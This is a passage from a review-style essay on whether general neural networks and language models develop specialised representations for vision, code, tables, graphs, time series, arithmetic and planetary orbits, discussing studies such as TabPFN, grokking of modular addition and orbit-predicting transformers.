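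Smaller specialized models have improved quickly. *SpatialMind* (November 2026) adds geometric information to a multimodal language model and reports a score of 72.3 on VSI-Bench, the best among models with 8 to 10 billion parameters. A version half that size scored 71.5. Both are still below the human average of 79, though larger models may do better. On another test, *SpatialBench* (2025), 33 people scored 96.4 overall. Models could extract visual information and handle simple relations, but fell far behind people when they had to plan or reason in several steps.

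The encoders may contribute to these failures. Brown and colleagues cite evidence that encoders trained to match pictures with captions miss fine visual detail. But removing the encoder did not help in their experiments. On the questions that depend most on vision, the encoder-free model scored 45.0 per cent, compared with 46.5 per cent for the model with an untrained encoder.

The transformer architecture is not the main obstacle either, at least for recovering the layout of a scene, since VGGT is a transformer and starts from a pretrained image encoder. VGGT differs most clearly from a typical multimodal language model in what it learns to predict. It has to output depths and camera positions, whereas a language model has to output text. Ge and colleagues found that a language model can improve at producing text for a long time while hardly using the arrangement of the picture.

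The amount and timing of visual training also matter. In *Beyond Language Modeling*, Tong, Fan and Nguyen (2026) found that vision needs much more data than language as models grow. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) reports that adding images late in training consistently weakens visual ability. Brown and colleagues also found weaker visual ability when they trained on text alone for the first quarter or more of the run, even though the total number of images stayed the same. Many developers still add vision to a finished language model.

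The training data and the task therefore seem more responsible than the encoder, but this is an inference from separate experiments. SpatialMind changed both the training and the design, so its high score doesn't show how much each contributed. Better visual training may also fail to fix some of the failures that SpatialBench found, because planning a route through a building takes several steps even for a person who sees every room perfectly.

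## Source code, tables and graphs in language models

Unlike photographs, source code, tables and graphs are already symbols, so a language model can take them as text, without an encoder or other special module. This makes them convenient for testing how far a general network can go. Code has also been part of the debate about superhuman intuition for longer than tables or graphs, because the earliest explicit proposal for designing a new sense concerned code.

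### A designed sense for code

In *What is a codic cortex?*, a message to a mailing list, Yudkowsky (2000) proposed a module, the codic cortex, that would perceive code as the visual cortex perceives a scene. He intended the analogy to be exact. Early stages of vision detect contrasts between neighbouring points of light, and later stages combine these into edges, surfaces and objects. The codic cortex would also start with small features, which might include a line that follows a pointer (a stored memory address) without checking that the address is valid. Another might be a guarantee that every pointer reaching that line is valid, which makes the missing check harmless. The highest stages would detect features of whole programs, such as how cleanly they divide into parts.

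A person reading a tic-tac-toe program works out what each line does and infers from that what the whole program does. Unless the program is very small, the reader loses track of the lines and starts to reason from memory of what they are supposed to do. Yudkowsky wanted an AI to see all the code and all its features at once, up to the limits of its working memory. He suggested running each line on about a hundred well-chosen inputs and a thousand random ones to get a statistical picture of its behaviour. He presumably included the well-chosen inputs because random ones would rarely expose errors such as dividing by x − 3 when x is 3.

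The codic cortex's only role would be to perceive code. Other parts of the mind would form concepts from the features it detects and write programs. A compiler, which translates code into machine instructions, detects some of the same features but does not have a codic cortex by this standard. Deep Blue also had no sense for chess, because it extracted features only from single boards, not from the whole tree of boards it was searching.

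Yudkowsky's *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002) added a criterion for choosing the features. His example was the Fibonacci sequence (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8), in which each number is the sum of the two before it. A recursive program finds a number by calling itself to find the two previous ones, while an iterative program keeps the last two numbers and repeatedly adds them. The module should perceive the two programs as the same code in two orientations, as people see the same chess pawn whichever way it tilts. But to find the thirtieth number, the simplest recursive version makes about 1.7 million calls and the iterative one does 28 additions, and a useful sense would have to register this difference as well as the similarity.

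The analogy has a problem because vision can ignore small details, such as ten thousand atoms missing from a wall, but changing one "<" to "<=" can make a program crash. Alan Turing also proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop. Yudkowsky anticipated part of this problem. He thought that a module that worked equally well on every possible program would probably be extracting the wrong features, since human vision also works only on the orderly kinds of picture that the world produces. Code that people write for a purpose is likewise a small, orderly part of all possible code. A quick impression could still miss the changed symbol, so the module would also need a slower check, much as a Go network needs search.

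He thought this sense might let a mind of fairly primitive general intelligence outperform human programmers. He also thought that writing a sensory module by hand could work, because senses rely less than other faculties on the rest of the mind. He listed billiard balls and a 100-by-100 Go board as easier domains than code for an early AI. Go programs have since learned most of their features from self-play.

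### From syntax trees to plain text

Engineers built neural networks around the structure of code, though with less ambitious goals. Before a computer can run a program, it has to parse the text into a syntax tree. The tree for the line "total = price + tax" has an assignment at the top, with "total" and an addition below it, and "price" and "tax" below the addition.

The best-known of these networks, code2vec, appeared in 2018. It described a piece of code by the paths between the leaves of its syntax tree. One path runs from "price" up to the addition and down to "tax", and another runs from "total" up to the assignment and down through the addition to "price". The network turned each path and the words at its ends into a vector, learned how much weight to give each vector, and added the weighted vectors to get one for the whole function. It was trained to predict a function's name from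 its contents. Later designs generated descriptions word by word from such paths, or added links between the places where a program uses the same variable. Because the parser supplied the grammar, none of these networks had to learn from examples how brackets match.

Language models have since taken over most of this work, and they read code as text. This loses no structure, because the parser builds its tree from the same text. A network with enough examples can therefore learn whatever grammar it needs. Text also includes comments, documentation, error messages and half-finished programs, which a parser either drops or rejects. The language models also had far more data and computation than the tree networks, so the change does not prove that text is the better representation.

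### Programming with tools and judging code at a glance

A language model can write a program, run it, read the error message and try again. *The Illusion of Replacement* (Rezaee, 2026), a review of whether language models can replace specialised ones, describes several systems that work this way. One, MLE-STAR, enters machine-learning competitions on the website Kaggle. It retrieves existing models, removes their parts one at a time to find out which matter most, and rewrites those. It earned medals in 64 per cent of the competitions its developers tested it on. In industry, a group of cooperating agents cut the time needed to prepare a model's input features from three weeks to one day.

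These results are impressive, but they come from search, much like the strength of a Go program that uses search. They don't show how good the model's first impression of a program is. One could measure this by showing a model some code and asking what it does, without letting it run anything or write out intermediate steps.

CRUXEval, a benchmark from 2024, partly tests intuition for code. Models must predict what a short Python function returns for a given input, or which input would produce a given output. Rezaee reports scores of 67 and 63 per cent for frontier models that were already good at writing code. A careful programmer with paper could trace most functions of this length correctly, so the models of that time did not have a superhuman sense for code. The figures are too old to show what current models can do. More recently, Claude wrote a small Go network without running it, which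 is a sign of what is possible without testing, although this may have involved a lot of written reasoning.

Language models became good programmers with broad knowledge and no separate module for code, whereas Yudkowsky imagined that a sense for code could make up for weak general intelligence. They also learned from an enormous amount of human-written code, so a model that recognises both Fibonacci programs may do so because each appeared thousands of times in its training data. A fair test of a codic sense would require the model to judge whether two unfamiliar algorithms, written with meaningless variable names, compute the same thing.

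### The standard transformer is not neutral

A general architecture still has inductive biases, and two studies from 2026 measured what the usual ones cost. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, published in July, changed only the transformer's nonlinear functions. Apart from attention, each block of a transformer computes

x ← W′ φ(Wx + b) + b′,

where W, W′, b and b′ are learned numbers and φ is a fixed function that acts on each number separately. If φ did nothing, the two multiplications would merge into one and the extra layer would be useless. The usual choice, called GeLU, leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes large negative ones to nearly zero.

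The researchers replaced φ, and a similar function inside attention, with flexible curves made of straight segments. They trained several networks together on one task while adjusting the shared curves. Then they froze the curves, discarded the networks and trained new networks from scratch. The new networks thus started with a bias toward certain solutions but none of the earlier networks' weights.

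The gains were large on small algorithmic tasks. Networks learned four-digit addition and nested arithmetic two to three times as fast, and results varied less between runs. A standard transformer that had learned to copy sequences of up to ten symbols failed completely on longer ones. An existing method of encoding position helped, and tuned curves helped further but did not solve the problem.

Curves tuned for one task rarely worked for others. Those tuned for addition also helped when the digits were reversed, but many others made a different task harder than it was for the standard transformer. The gains on ordinary text were small, and next-token accuracy on children's stories usually rose by about half a percentage point or less. Code gained relatively more than prose, and curves tuned on one language or code dataset mostly worked on the others.

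The same group followed this in November with *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), for which they trained over 6,000 models on seven datasets of prose, code and school mathematics. Tuned curves improved results on all seven, although the researchers passed only 128 numbers to each new model. Curves tuned on tokens in scrambled order worked very poorly, so the useful curves must reflect the structure of the data and not just its vocabulary.

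Curves tuned on language did about as well on mathematics as the standard ones, but curves tuned on mathematics did worse than the standard ones on language and code. Within mathematics, tuned curves improved a model trained on all 56 types of question by 1.3 percentage points, but improved models trained on a single type by between 3.5 and 7.5 points. A general-purpose transformer therefore seems to be a compromise that favours language.

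All these models were tiny, with 40 to 120 million parameters in the November study. On language and code, the researchers measured how well the models predicted text, not how well they could program. In the July paper, the researchers concede that the effects of architecture may vanish with more data. Convolution's advantage in image recognition did shrink as datasets grew. The studies also do little to support hand-designed modules, because the curve came from training on a dataset that people chose, and nobody worked out what addition requires and wrote it into the network.

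Theory suggests that some biases may matter more than others. Rezaee describes a proof about function composition, which is needed to work out, for example, who employs Anna's mother from a list of mothers and a list of employers. A transformer with one layer of standard attention can't answer such questions in general unless its size grows polynomially with the length of the lists. With a modified form of attention, one layer of constant size is enough. Language models have many layers, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly, but it shows that changing the architecture can achieve what would otherwise take a much larger network.

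### Four abilities that are easy to confuse

Rezaee's review, dated August 2026, covers 186 papers on nine kinds of data, including tables, graphs, time series, code and proteins. He separates four abilities that people tend to confuse when they say a model understands a structure. An example of such structure is that the order of the rows in a table of borrowers has no effect on whether any of them will repay.

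- A model can *describe* this if it can state that row order is irrelevant.
- Its input can *preserve* the relevant structure if the text still contains all the information about the borrowers.
- It can *compute* with the structure if its predictions really stay the same when someone shuffles the rows.
- It can *learn* the structure if it acquires this behaviour from a realistic amount of data and computation.

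One can measure the third ability as

max over π of |f(x) − f(π(x))|,

where x is the table, π a reordering and f(x) the model's prediction. The result is zero for a model that ignores row order completely. A table of only ten rows has 3,628,800 orders, so in practice researchers would have to sample them. Only two studies in the review measured anything of this kind, and both used a weaker version. Nearly all the others reported only accuracy.

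Rezaee finds that language models can describe the relevant structure in all nine kinds of data, but that evidence for the other abilities is much patchier. He screened the papers alone, and a check against a second rater gave an agreement score of 0.53, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. About 40 per cent of the papers had no confirmed peer review. Coverage is very uneven. His conclusion that language models cannot compute the structure of code rests on CRUXEval alone, and he calls the conclusions about the thinly covered areas directional. For graphs and time series, he relies on more direct experiments.

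### The same graph in different words

A graph is a set of points, called nodes, with links between some of them. In *Talk like a Graph*, Fatemi, Halcrow and Perozzi (2023) gave Google's PaLM 62B simple questions about graphs and changed only the way the text described each graph. An "adjacency" description lists pairs of connected nodes. An "incident" description lists all the neighbours of each node. A "friendship" description gives the nodes names such as David and describes the links as friendships. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the model received no worked examples.

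| Description | Listing a node's neighbours | Counting a node's neighbours | Is there a link between two nodes? | Is there a closed loop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident | 53.8 | 25.0 | 39.6 | 68.8 |
| Adjacency | 19.8 | 12.4 | 45.8 | 71.6 |
| Friendship | 4.0 | 11.2 | 46.6 | 82.0 |

The incident description lists a node's neighbours in one place, so the model only has to copy them. With pairs, the model must collect them from throughout the text. No description was best for every question, and some of the apparent successes are weak evidence of ability. Always answering "yes" to the question about loops would have scored 82 per cent, and always answering "no" to the question about links would have scored 54 per cent, more than any description achieved.

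Across nine ways of describing a graph and several styles of prompt, the gap in accuracy between the best and worst description ranged from 4.8 to 61.8 percentage points. The gap was largest for counting neighbours after seeing worked examples, where accuracy ranged from 13.4 to 75.2 per cent. Rewording questions about links to ask whether two people were friends, instead of mentioning nodes, also raised the accuracy of a small version of PaLM 2 from 42.8 to 60.8 per cent.

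A list of pairs and a list of neighbours contain exactly the same links, and a short program could convert either into the other. So Rezaee seems wrong, by his own definition, to take these differences as evidence that text fails to preserve the structure of a graph. The person who worded the graph chose its representation, and the model couldn't use the same information equally well in every wording. Fatemi and colleagues give much the same explanation when they say that the incident description makes the relevant information more accessible.

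PaLM is several generations old, and a current model that can reason at length or write a program would probably answer most of these questions correctly. The underlying cause remains, though. A standard language model records the position of each token and lets each token draw only on earlier ones, so the order of the links can affect its answer. In work that Rezaee cites, researchers had to replace both mechanisms before they could prove that order made no difference. In another study, the *Talk like a Graph* researchers trained a small encoder to pass graphs directly to the language model, which raised accuracy by up to 73 points compared with text.

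### Forecasts that did not need the language model

A time series is a list of measurements in order, such as hourly electricity use. Because text is also a sequence, several groups put pretrained language models inside forecasting systems, hoping that a network that had learned patterns in sentences would also be good at patterns in numbers. In *Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?*, Tan, Merrill and colleagues (2024) removed the language model from three popular systems of this kind and left the rest of each system unchanged. In one version they put nothing in its place, in another a single attention layer, and in a third a single transformer block. Neither replacement was pretrained.

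They compared the versions on 13 datasets using two measures of error, giving 26 comparisons per system. A version without the language model had the lowest error in all 26 comparisons for Time-LLM, 22 for CALF and 19 for OneFitsAll. These counts make the language models look somewhat worse than they were, because each original was compared with three alternatives. If all four versions were equally good, the original would come first in about 6.5 of the 26 comparisons. The original OneFitsAll came first in seven, so its language model seems to have made no difference, whereas the one in Time-LLM probably increased the error. The single transformer block had a lower average absolute error than the full Time-LLM on ten of the 13 datasets and tied on one.

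Other tests led to the same conclusion. Replacing the pretrained weights with random ones did not affect accuracy, and the language models gave no advantage when only a tenth of the training data was available. Shuffling the input also made little difference, which is strange because a forecast should depend on what happened last. Removing the language model reduced CALF from 180 million parameters to 8 million, and in some cases it cut training and running time by a factor of up to a thousand.

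The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) calls the evidence on this question mixed. It warns that removing the language model while also changing the encoder, preprocessing or tuning amounts to testing a different system. Tan and colleagues mostly avoided this problem by keeping the original code and settings. But they tested only systems based on GPT-2 and LLaMA, and they do not claim that language models will never be useful for time series. A language model could still help, for example, when a forecast depends on information in the text of a news report.

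The failure is also weak evidence against general architectures. Rezaee describes two models trained on time series. Chronos uses a standard language-model architecture, trained on numbers instead of words, and TiRex, a recurrent network with no language model, had the best results on a large forecasting benchmark. The failed assumption was that a representation learned from text would suit measurements.

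### TabPFN: a bias made of invented tables

Most of the world's business and medical records are in tables, and for years the best way to make predictions from them was to combine many decision trees, each a short series of yes-or-no questions. A language model can do better when there are only a handful of examples, provided the columns have informative names. If a column is named "cholesterol" and the task is to predict heart disease, the model can use what it learned about cholesterol in training. According to Rezaee, trees overtake language models as the number of examples grows, and trees need far less computation.

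Some larger claims for language models have not held up. Tabula-8B's developers reported that their language model, trained on tables, beat tree-based and other methods by 5 to 15 percentage points. Other researchers later trained the same base model to follow general instructions, without any tables, and it reached 92 per cent of Tabula-8B's average accuracy. They also found test data in Tabula-8B's training set. An independent audit found such contamination in four of eight widely used collections of tables.

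TabPFN, which first appeared in 2022, is a transformer that works on the numbers in a table and uses no language. Its designers wrote a program that invents tables. The program makes up a network of causes and effects, with a preference for simple ones, generates rows from it and picks one column as the answer to predict. TabPFN trained on a huge number of these tables. Each time, it received some complete rows D and the features x of a new row, and had to predict the missing answer y. Training minimised

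−log q(y | x, D),

where q is the probability that the network gives to the correct answer. The best possible predictions are

q(y | x, D) = Σ p(r | D) · p(y | x, r),

summed over every rule r that the program could have used. The network should therefore weigh each rule by how often the program uses it and how well it fits the rows.

Suppose the program uses rule A four times as often as rule B, and neither rule has exceptions. If all the borrowers in a table fit both rules, and A predicts that a new borrower will repay while B predicts a default, the correct probability of repayment is 80 per cent. Adding one borrower who contradicts A would reduce it to zero. TabPFN computes this kind of estimate for a real table in a single pass, without adjusting its weights.

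That makes TabPFN a good example of machine intuition. A person cannot glance at a thousand rows of numbers and give calibrated odds for the next one. Automated systems usually search for a good predictor by training many different models and keeping the best. Rezaee reports that TabPFN matched such systems on small datasets while running 230 times as fast, and that its successors can handle up to 10,000 rows. Like the network in AlphaGo Zero, TabPFN replaces a slow search with a fast judgement, at least on tables like those its designers imagined. In a comparison on 142 datasets, such networks did best on small and medium-sized tables in which the new cases resembled the old ones. When the data shifted over time or between groups, trees and other methods were as good or better.

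TabPFN is hard to assign to one of the two routes. Teney and colleagues list it among transformers that incorporate domain knowledge, whereas Rezaee says that its bias comes mainly from its training tasks, not from an architecture made for tables. Both are partly right, because its designers put their beliefs about tables into the program that generates its training tables. Data augmentation does the same on a smaller scale. But the beliefs built into TabPFN are so broad (causes have effects, and simple rules are more common than complicated ones) that it also forecasts time series with little adaptation, and can compete with well-tuned graph networks if someone adds a summary of each node's neighbours to its row. In the graph case, a person has again supplied the structure.

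### Where the specialisation went

Rezaee describes specialisation in such cases as "relocated rather than eliminated". His main evidence is that three research communities with no authors in common added structure back after trying to do without it. Protein researchers first trained language models on sequences alone, then added symbols for the chain's local shape to the vocabulary. Researchers working on tables kept a language model for the words but connected the cells through a graph. Chemists first wrote molecules as strings of characters, then attached tools that work on the molecular graph when smaller models failed to track rings and branches.

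The pattern is real, but published results may exaggerate it, because an added component that improves a score is easier to publish than a finding that the plain model was good enough. MoLFormer is also a counterexample from chemistry. It learned from strings describing 1.1 billion molecules, with no graphs, and outperformed several graph networks on a range of tasks.

The phrase fits the earlier case of SimpleFold, where the specialisation moved from the architecture into the training data, but not that of vision transformers, which caught up with convolutional networks without anyone having to reintroduce convolution elsewhere.

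Rezaee's conclusion is also narrower than it may sound. He asks whether a language model can replace a specialised one when the data reach it as words, and finds no case in which it did so under fully matched conditions. TabPFN, Chronos and MoLFormer are not counterexamples to that, but all three use fairly general transformers that learned from data in a suitable form. He also found no study that increased the size of a language model and a specialised model together and measured

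Δ(N) = L(general) − L(specialised),

the difference between their errors at each size N. Brehmer and colleagues made that comparison for rigid bodies, and Ngo and Ravanbakhsh for molecules, but in neither case did the data reach the general network as words.

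## Arithmetic and planetary orbits: what general networks represent

Addition and planetary orbits are useful for checking what a network has learned, because people know the exact structure of both and can look for it inside the network. General networks form representations specialized for the task without anyone designing them, though these are not always the ones a mathematician or physicist would have chosen.

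### Addition as rotation

On a 12-hour clock, nine o'clock plus seven hours is four o'clock, because 9 + 7 = 16 and 16 − 12 = 4. Mathematicians call this modular addition. Turning the hour hand gives the same answer. The hand moves 30 degrees each hour, so it starts at 270 degrees for nine o'clock and turns another 210 degrees in seven hours. The total is 480 degrees, which is one full turn plus 120 degrees, and 120 degrees is four o'clock. This method doesn't require subtracting 12, because a full turn brings the hand back to the same position.

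A network can do the same by storing each angle as two numbers, its cosine and its sine, and combining them with the identity

cos(α + β) = cos α · cos β − sin α · sin β.

For 270 and 210 degrees this gives 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × (−0.5) = −0.5, the cosine of 120 degrees. A similar identity gives the sine, and the cosine and sine together identify four o'clock.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found that small transformers trained on modular addition had learned this method. The researchers identified it from the networks' weights and activity, then checked their explanation by removing parts of that activity. The networks were given no information about circles. Each number was input as an arbitrary symbol, so at the start of training nothing indicated that 8 comes between 7 and 9.

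With only one circle, the correct answer scores only slightly higher than its neighbours. Suppose the sum is four o'clock and the network scores each hour by the cosine of its angle from the sum. Four o'clock scores 1, but three and five o'clock each score 0.87, and with 113 numbers on the circle the neighbours would score over 0.998. A second circle, on which each hour covers 150 degrees, widens the gap. Three and five o'clock score −0.87 on that circle, so their totals fall to zero, while four o'clock totals 2 and no other hour totals more than 1. Nanda's networks used three to eight such circles, according to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025).

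The networks also showed grokking, a long delay between memorising the training examples and generalising to new ones. For thousands of rounds of training, such a network answers every training question correctly and nearly every new question wrongly. Then its accuracy on new questions rises steeply. Nanda and colleagues found that the change inside the network was gradual. The network first memorises the answers, then slowly builds the rotation method alongside them, and finally discards them. A network that seems only to have memorised may therefore have already built much of a better representation.

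*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm* cites work in which different training settings produced qualitatively different mechanisms for the same task. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) proposes a theory of how the circles arise in simple two-layer networks. It compares the process to a lottery because the random starting weights influence which circles win.

### Numbers in language models

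A network trained only on modular addition has every reason to learn circles. Language models learn arithmetic as a by-product of predicting text, yet Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found circles there too. They studied three models with 6 to 8 billion parameters (GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B) and described each number a by nine quantities: a itself, and

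cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

A circle with T = 10 repeats every ten numbers, so it records the last digit. One with T = 2 records whether the number is odd or even. Combining a straight line with a circle gives a helix, like the thread of a screw. Kantamneni and Tegmark call the whole shape a generalised helix.

To test whether the models use this shape, the researchers replaced a model's internal activity for one number with the activity the helix predicts for another, and measured how far the answer shifted. In GPT-J, using the helix's nine quantities had about 86 per cent of the effect of copying all the activity in the same layer. Early layers carry the two numbers to the end of the question, middle layers build the helix for their sum, and later layers turn it into an answer.

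The description is incomplete. For multiplying by 1.5, the helix had only about 66 per cent of the full effect, and a general statistical summary did better, so the models probably represent numbers in other ways too. The researchers also could not isolate the step in which GPT-J combines two helices into one. They suspect it uses the trigonometric identity above, but have not shown this.

The circles are purpose-built in the sense that they make addition easy, and nobody put them in the architecture. But their periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100 come from the decimal system, which people invented. They also represent facts that every schoolchild knows, unlike the AlphaZero concepts that grandmasters had not seen.

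The months of the year are a clearer example, because a circle of twelve would suit them exactly. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, confirmed that Llama 3.1 8B does arrange the months in a circle, but found that it does not use this circle to work out which month comes six months after August. It adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and later converts 14 into February.

The researchers established this by moving the model's internal activity from one question to another. Activity from "6 + 8 =" made the model answer "February" to an unrelated question about months. Activity from the question about August made it answer 14, or sometimes 114, to an unrelated sum. The number 14 would never have appeared if the model had been counting around a circle of months. The same 28 neurons, about 0.2 per cent of those in their layer, did the addition for months, weekdays, hours and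 ordinary sums.

Most people would also work out 9 + 7 on a clock by getting 16 and then subtracting 12. Llama's method needs an extra step, but it lets one small adding module handle four kinds of question. The result is also a reason not to assume that a network uses every neat pattern researchers find in it.

### A sense of line length

A person writing a birthday card can see when a line is running out of room, but a language model receives only a sequence of tokens. Yet when Claude 3.5 Haiku continues text with a fixed line width, it breaks the lines in the right places from about the third line onwards. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first published by Anthropic in October 2025) explains how the model does this.

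Suppose the line width is 50 characters and the current line has 42. A space and the word "tin" would bring the total to 46, which fits, but a space and "aluminum" would bring it to 51. The model has to infer the width from earlier lines, count the characters in the current one, work out how much room is left and compare that with the length of a word it has not yet written.

Claude represents the character count as a position on a curve that winds through six dimensions. The winding keeps neighbouring counts distinguishable in a small space. Fitting 150 counts along a straight line would require either a very large range of values or gaps so small that noise would blur neighbouring counts together. Giving each count its own dimension would take 150 dimensions.

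The curve also makes it easy to compare the count with the line width, which the model represents on a similar curve. An attention head, a part of the model that moves information between tokens, rotates one curve relative to the other so that they match when the count is slightly below the width. A strong match means the end of the line is near. This head alone would not distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, so the model combines several heads with different offsets. The model represents the remaining space and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't.

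When the researchers replaced the character count with a different one, the model's decision about the line break changed accordingly. They also found sequences of characters that disrupt the counting, which they compare to visual illusions.

Sotala and Yudkowsky imagined that designers would give machines new senses for domains such as source code. In this case, ordinary training on text gave Claude something like a sense, including detectors that each respond to a range of positions, as some neurons in mouse brains do. This shows that a general network can build a fairly elaborate module for a task its designers probably never thought about, although this module gives Claude no advantage over people, who can look at the page.

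### Building the geometry in

If circles suit modular addition, a designer could build a suitable geometry into the network and avoid the long delay before it generalises. Yildirim tested this idea with one-layer transformers in *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (March 2026). In an ordinary transformer, the vector that represents a token can change in both direction and length. Yildirim rescaled these vectors to length 1 after each step, which put them all on a sphere, and limited the size of the network's outputs. The network could then store information only in the vectors' directions, as a clock shows the time by the direction of its hands.

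The table shows the average number of epochs, or full passes through the training data, before the networks generalised, over ten runs of each kind. For multiplication, the threshold for generalising was 95 per cent accuracy on new questions.

| Task | Ordinary network | Network on a sphere |
|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 113 | 54,160 | 2,400 |
| Multiplication modulo 113 | 28,220 | 2,320 |
| Combining permutations of five objects | 39,900 (8 of 10 runs succeeded) | No run succeeded |

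The speed-up depends on the training settings. When Yildirim made each training step six times as large, the ordinary network needed only 7,800 epochs to learn addition, and the best spherical network without built-in circles needed 820. Keeping only the five strongest frequencies in the spherical networks preserved over 99 per cent of their accuracy, which shows that they still learned circles. In the original setting, building suitable circles into the network before training only reduced the average from 2,400 epochs to 2,120, so most of the benefit came from ruling out other kinds of solution.

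A permutation is a way of rearranging objects, and five objects have 120 permutations. The network had to find the single permutation that has the same effect as two in succession. Unlike in addition, the order matters. Swapping the first two letters of ABCDE and then moving the first letter to the end gives ACDEB, while doing the two steps in the opposite order gives CBDEA. Rotations of a circle cannot represent permutations because the order of rotations makes no difference. Turning a clock hand by 270 degrees and then by 210 gives the same result as turning it by 210 and then by 270. Networks that succeed on this task use other structures, such as a division of the permutations into related groups.

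The spherical networks learned every training example of the permutation task but stayed close to chance on new ones for all 100,000 epochs. This failure is more serious than slow learning because a designer couldn't tell from the training score that the geometry was wrong. Designers can shorten training greatly by building in circular geometry when they know a task is circular, but if they guess the structure of an unfamiliar domain, they may prevent the network from ever finding it, where a general network would have succeeded in most runs. Similarly, Teney and colleagues found that nonlinear functions tuned for one task rarely helped on others.

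Yildirim's explanation of the failure is plausible but unproven. The vectors had 128 dimensions, and the order of rotations matters on a sphere in three or more dimensions, so a sphere can contain structures that a circle cannot. Yildirim does not claim that the sphere makes the task impossible. A softer constraint may avoid the problem. The nGPT design keeps its vectors on a sphere but learns how strongly to scale each dimension, and its developers reported training language models 4 to 20 times as fast.

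### Predicting orbits without finding the force

In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, which predicted their positions very well. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a force,

F = G · m₁ · m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the sun and the planet, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Newton's law also applies to falling apples and tides, which Kepler's ellipses do not cover.

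In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a transformer trained to predict orbits, as Kepler could, would also learn the Newtonian mechanics that explains them. They trained one with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions. It predicted positions in new solar systems with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. They then fine-tuned it to predict forces, reasoning that a network that had learned Newtonian mechanics would need only a few examples.

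The model predicted forces poorly, even for our own solar system. The researchers also applied symbolic regression, which searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers, to its predictions for five samples of solar systems. They got five different formulas, none close to Newton's, and three did not include distance at all. When they gave another model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure recovered Newton's law every time.

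The five strange formulas do not show that the transformer contained five strange laws, because symbolic regression will fit some formula to any set of bad predictions. The comparison was also uneven, because the other model received the masses as inputs and the transformer did not. A planet twice as heavy follows practically the same orbit but feels twice the force, so positions alone give very little information about a planet's mass. The lack of mass inputs does not explain why distance was missing from three of the formulas.

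Vafa and colleagues found a similar failure when they trained several kinds of network to predict moves in the board game Othello. The networks usually chose legal moves, but when fine-tuned to reconstruct the board, they often got it wrong. The incorrect boards frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one. The networks had learned only as much about the board as they needed to predict the next move.

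### Kepler's solution inside the network

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, replied that the orbit experiment had made the physics unnecessarily hard to find. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate symbol, so the network started with no information about which bins were neighbours. Liu and colleagues found that the trained network had only partly learned this. Without an accurate map of space, it could hardly calculate distances or the forces that depend on them.

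They gave new transformers the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training so that small errors would not accumulate. On simpler simulated orbits, a network with access to 100 earlier positions learned Kepler's solution. Its internal activity encoded the ellipse's dimensions and orientation almost perfectly, with an R² of about 0.998, and the force less precisely, at about 0.9.

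The researchers then let a network see only the two most recent positions. For short time steps,

x(next) ≈ 2 · x(now) − x(before) + a · Δt²,

where Δt is the length of a step and a is the acceleration, which is proportional to the force. If a planet has moved from 10 to 12, it would reach 14 with no force acting on it. If gravity slows it, it might reach 13.9, and the network has to work out the missing 0.1. Two positions are too few for fitting an ellipse directly, so the network learned to calculate the force, which was now present in its activity with an R² of about 0.999.

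The version that learned Newton's solution predicted less accurately over long stretches, because noise affects a prediction based on two positions more than one based on a hundred. Training only for prediction therefore did not favor that solution. Fitting an ellipse is a systematic and sensible way to predict an orbit, and calling the result a failure assumes that the network should have learned to handle tasks it was not trained for.

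This reply partly supports building in structure. Liu and colleagues describe their changes as minimal, and the assumption that the near future depends on the recent past is far more general than Newton's law. But they knew that two positions were enough because they already knew the physics, and they acknowledge that they found the force by looking for it. In a domain whose laws are unknown, researchers would have to choose the number of past steps by trial and error. For orbits, choosing by prediction error would have led them towards a Keplerian model.

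### Order, disorder and convergence

Some researchers think that disorder is common in networks that give correct answers. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, compared small networks that draw the same picture. Some came from a website where visitors repeatedly chose images they liked and the program bred new ones from them. Ordinary training produced the others. In a network from the website that draws a skull, changing a single weight could open or close the mouth. In a trained network that draws a practically identical skull, changing single weights mostly distorted the picture in ways that made no sense.

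This is good evidence that a network can produce a correct output from a muddled representation. But a network trained to reproduce one picture never has to draw a skull with its mouth open, so training doesn't reward it for representing the mouth as a unit. The modular addition networks were tested on problems that were not in their training data, and the ones that solved them had orderly representations.

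Researchers also disagree about how language models do arithmetic. Vafa and colleagues cite two studies, one on Othello and one on arithmetic, that found a "bag of heuristics" instead of a coherent method. For arithmetic, the two descriptions may be compatible. A neuron that responds to even answers looks like a rule of thumb on its own, but combined with neurons that respond to other periods, it can identify the exact sum. The 28 neurons that Feucht and colleagues found form clusters of this kind.

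If different networks learn similar representations, they may have found something real about the world. Huh and colleagues argued in 2024 that models are converging on a shared statistical picture of reality as they grow, even when some learn from images and others from text. They compared models by checking whether inputs that are similar in one model's representation are also similar in another's.

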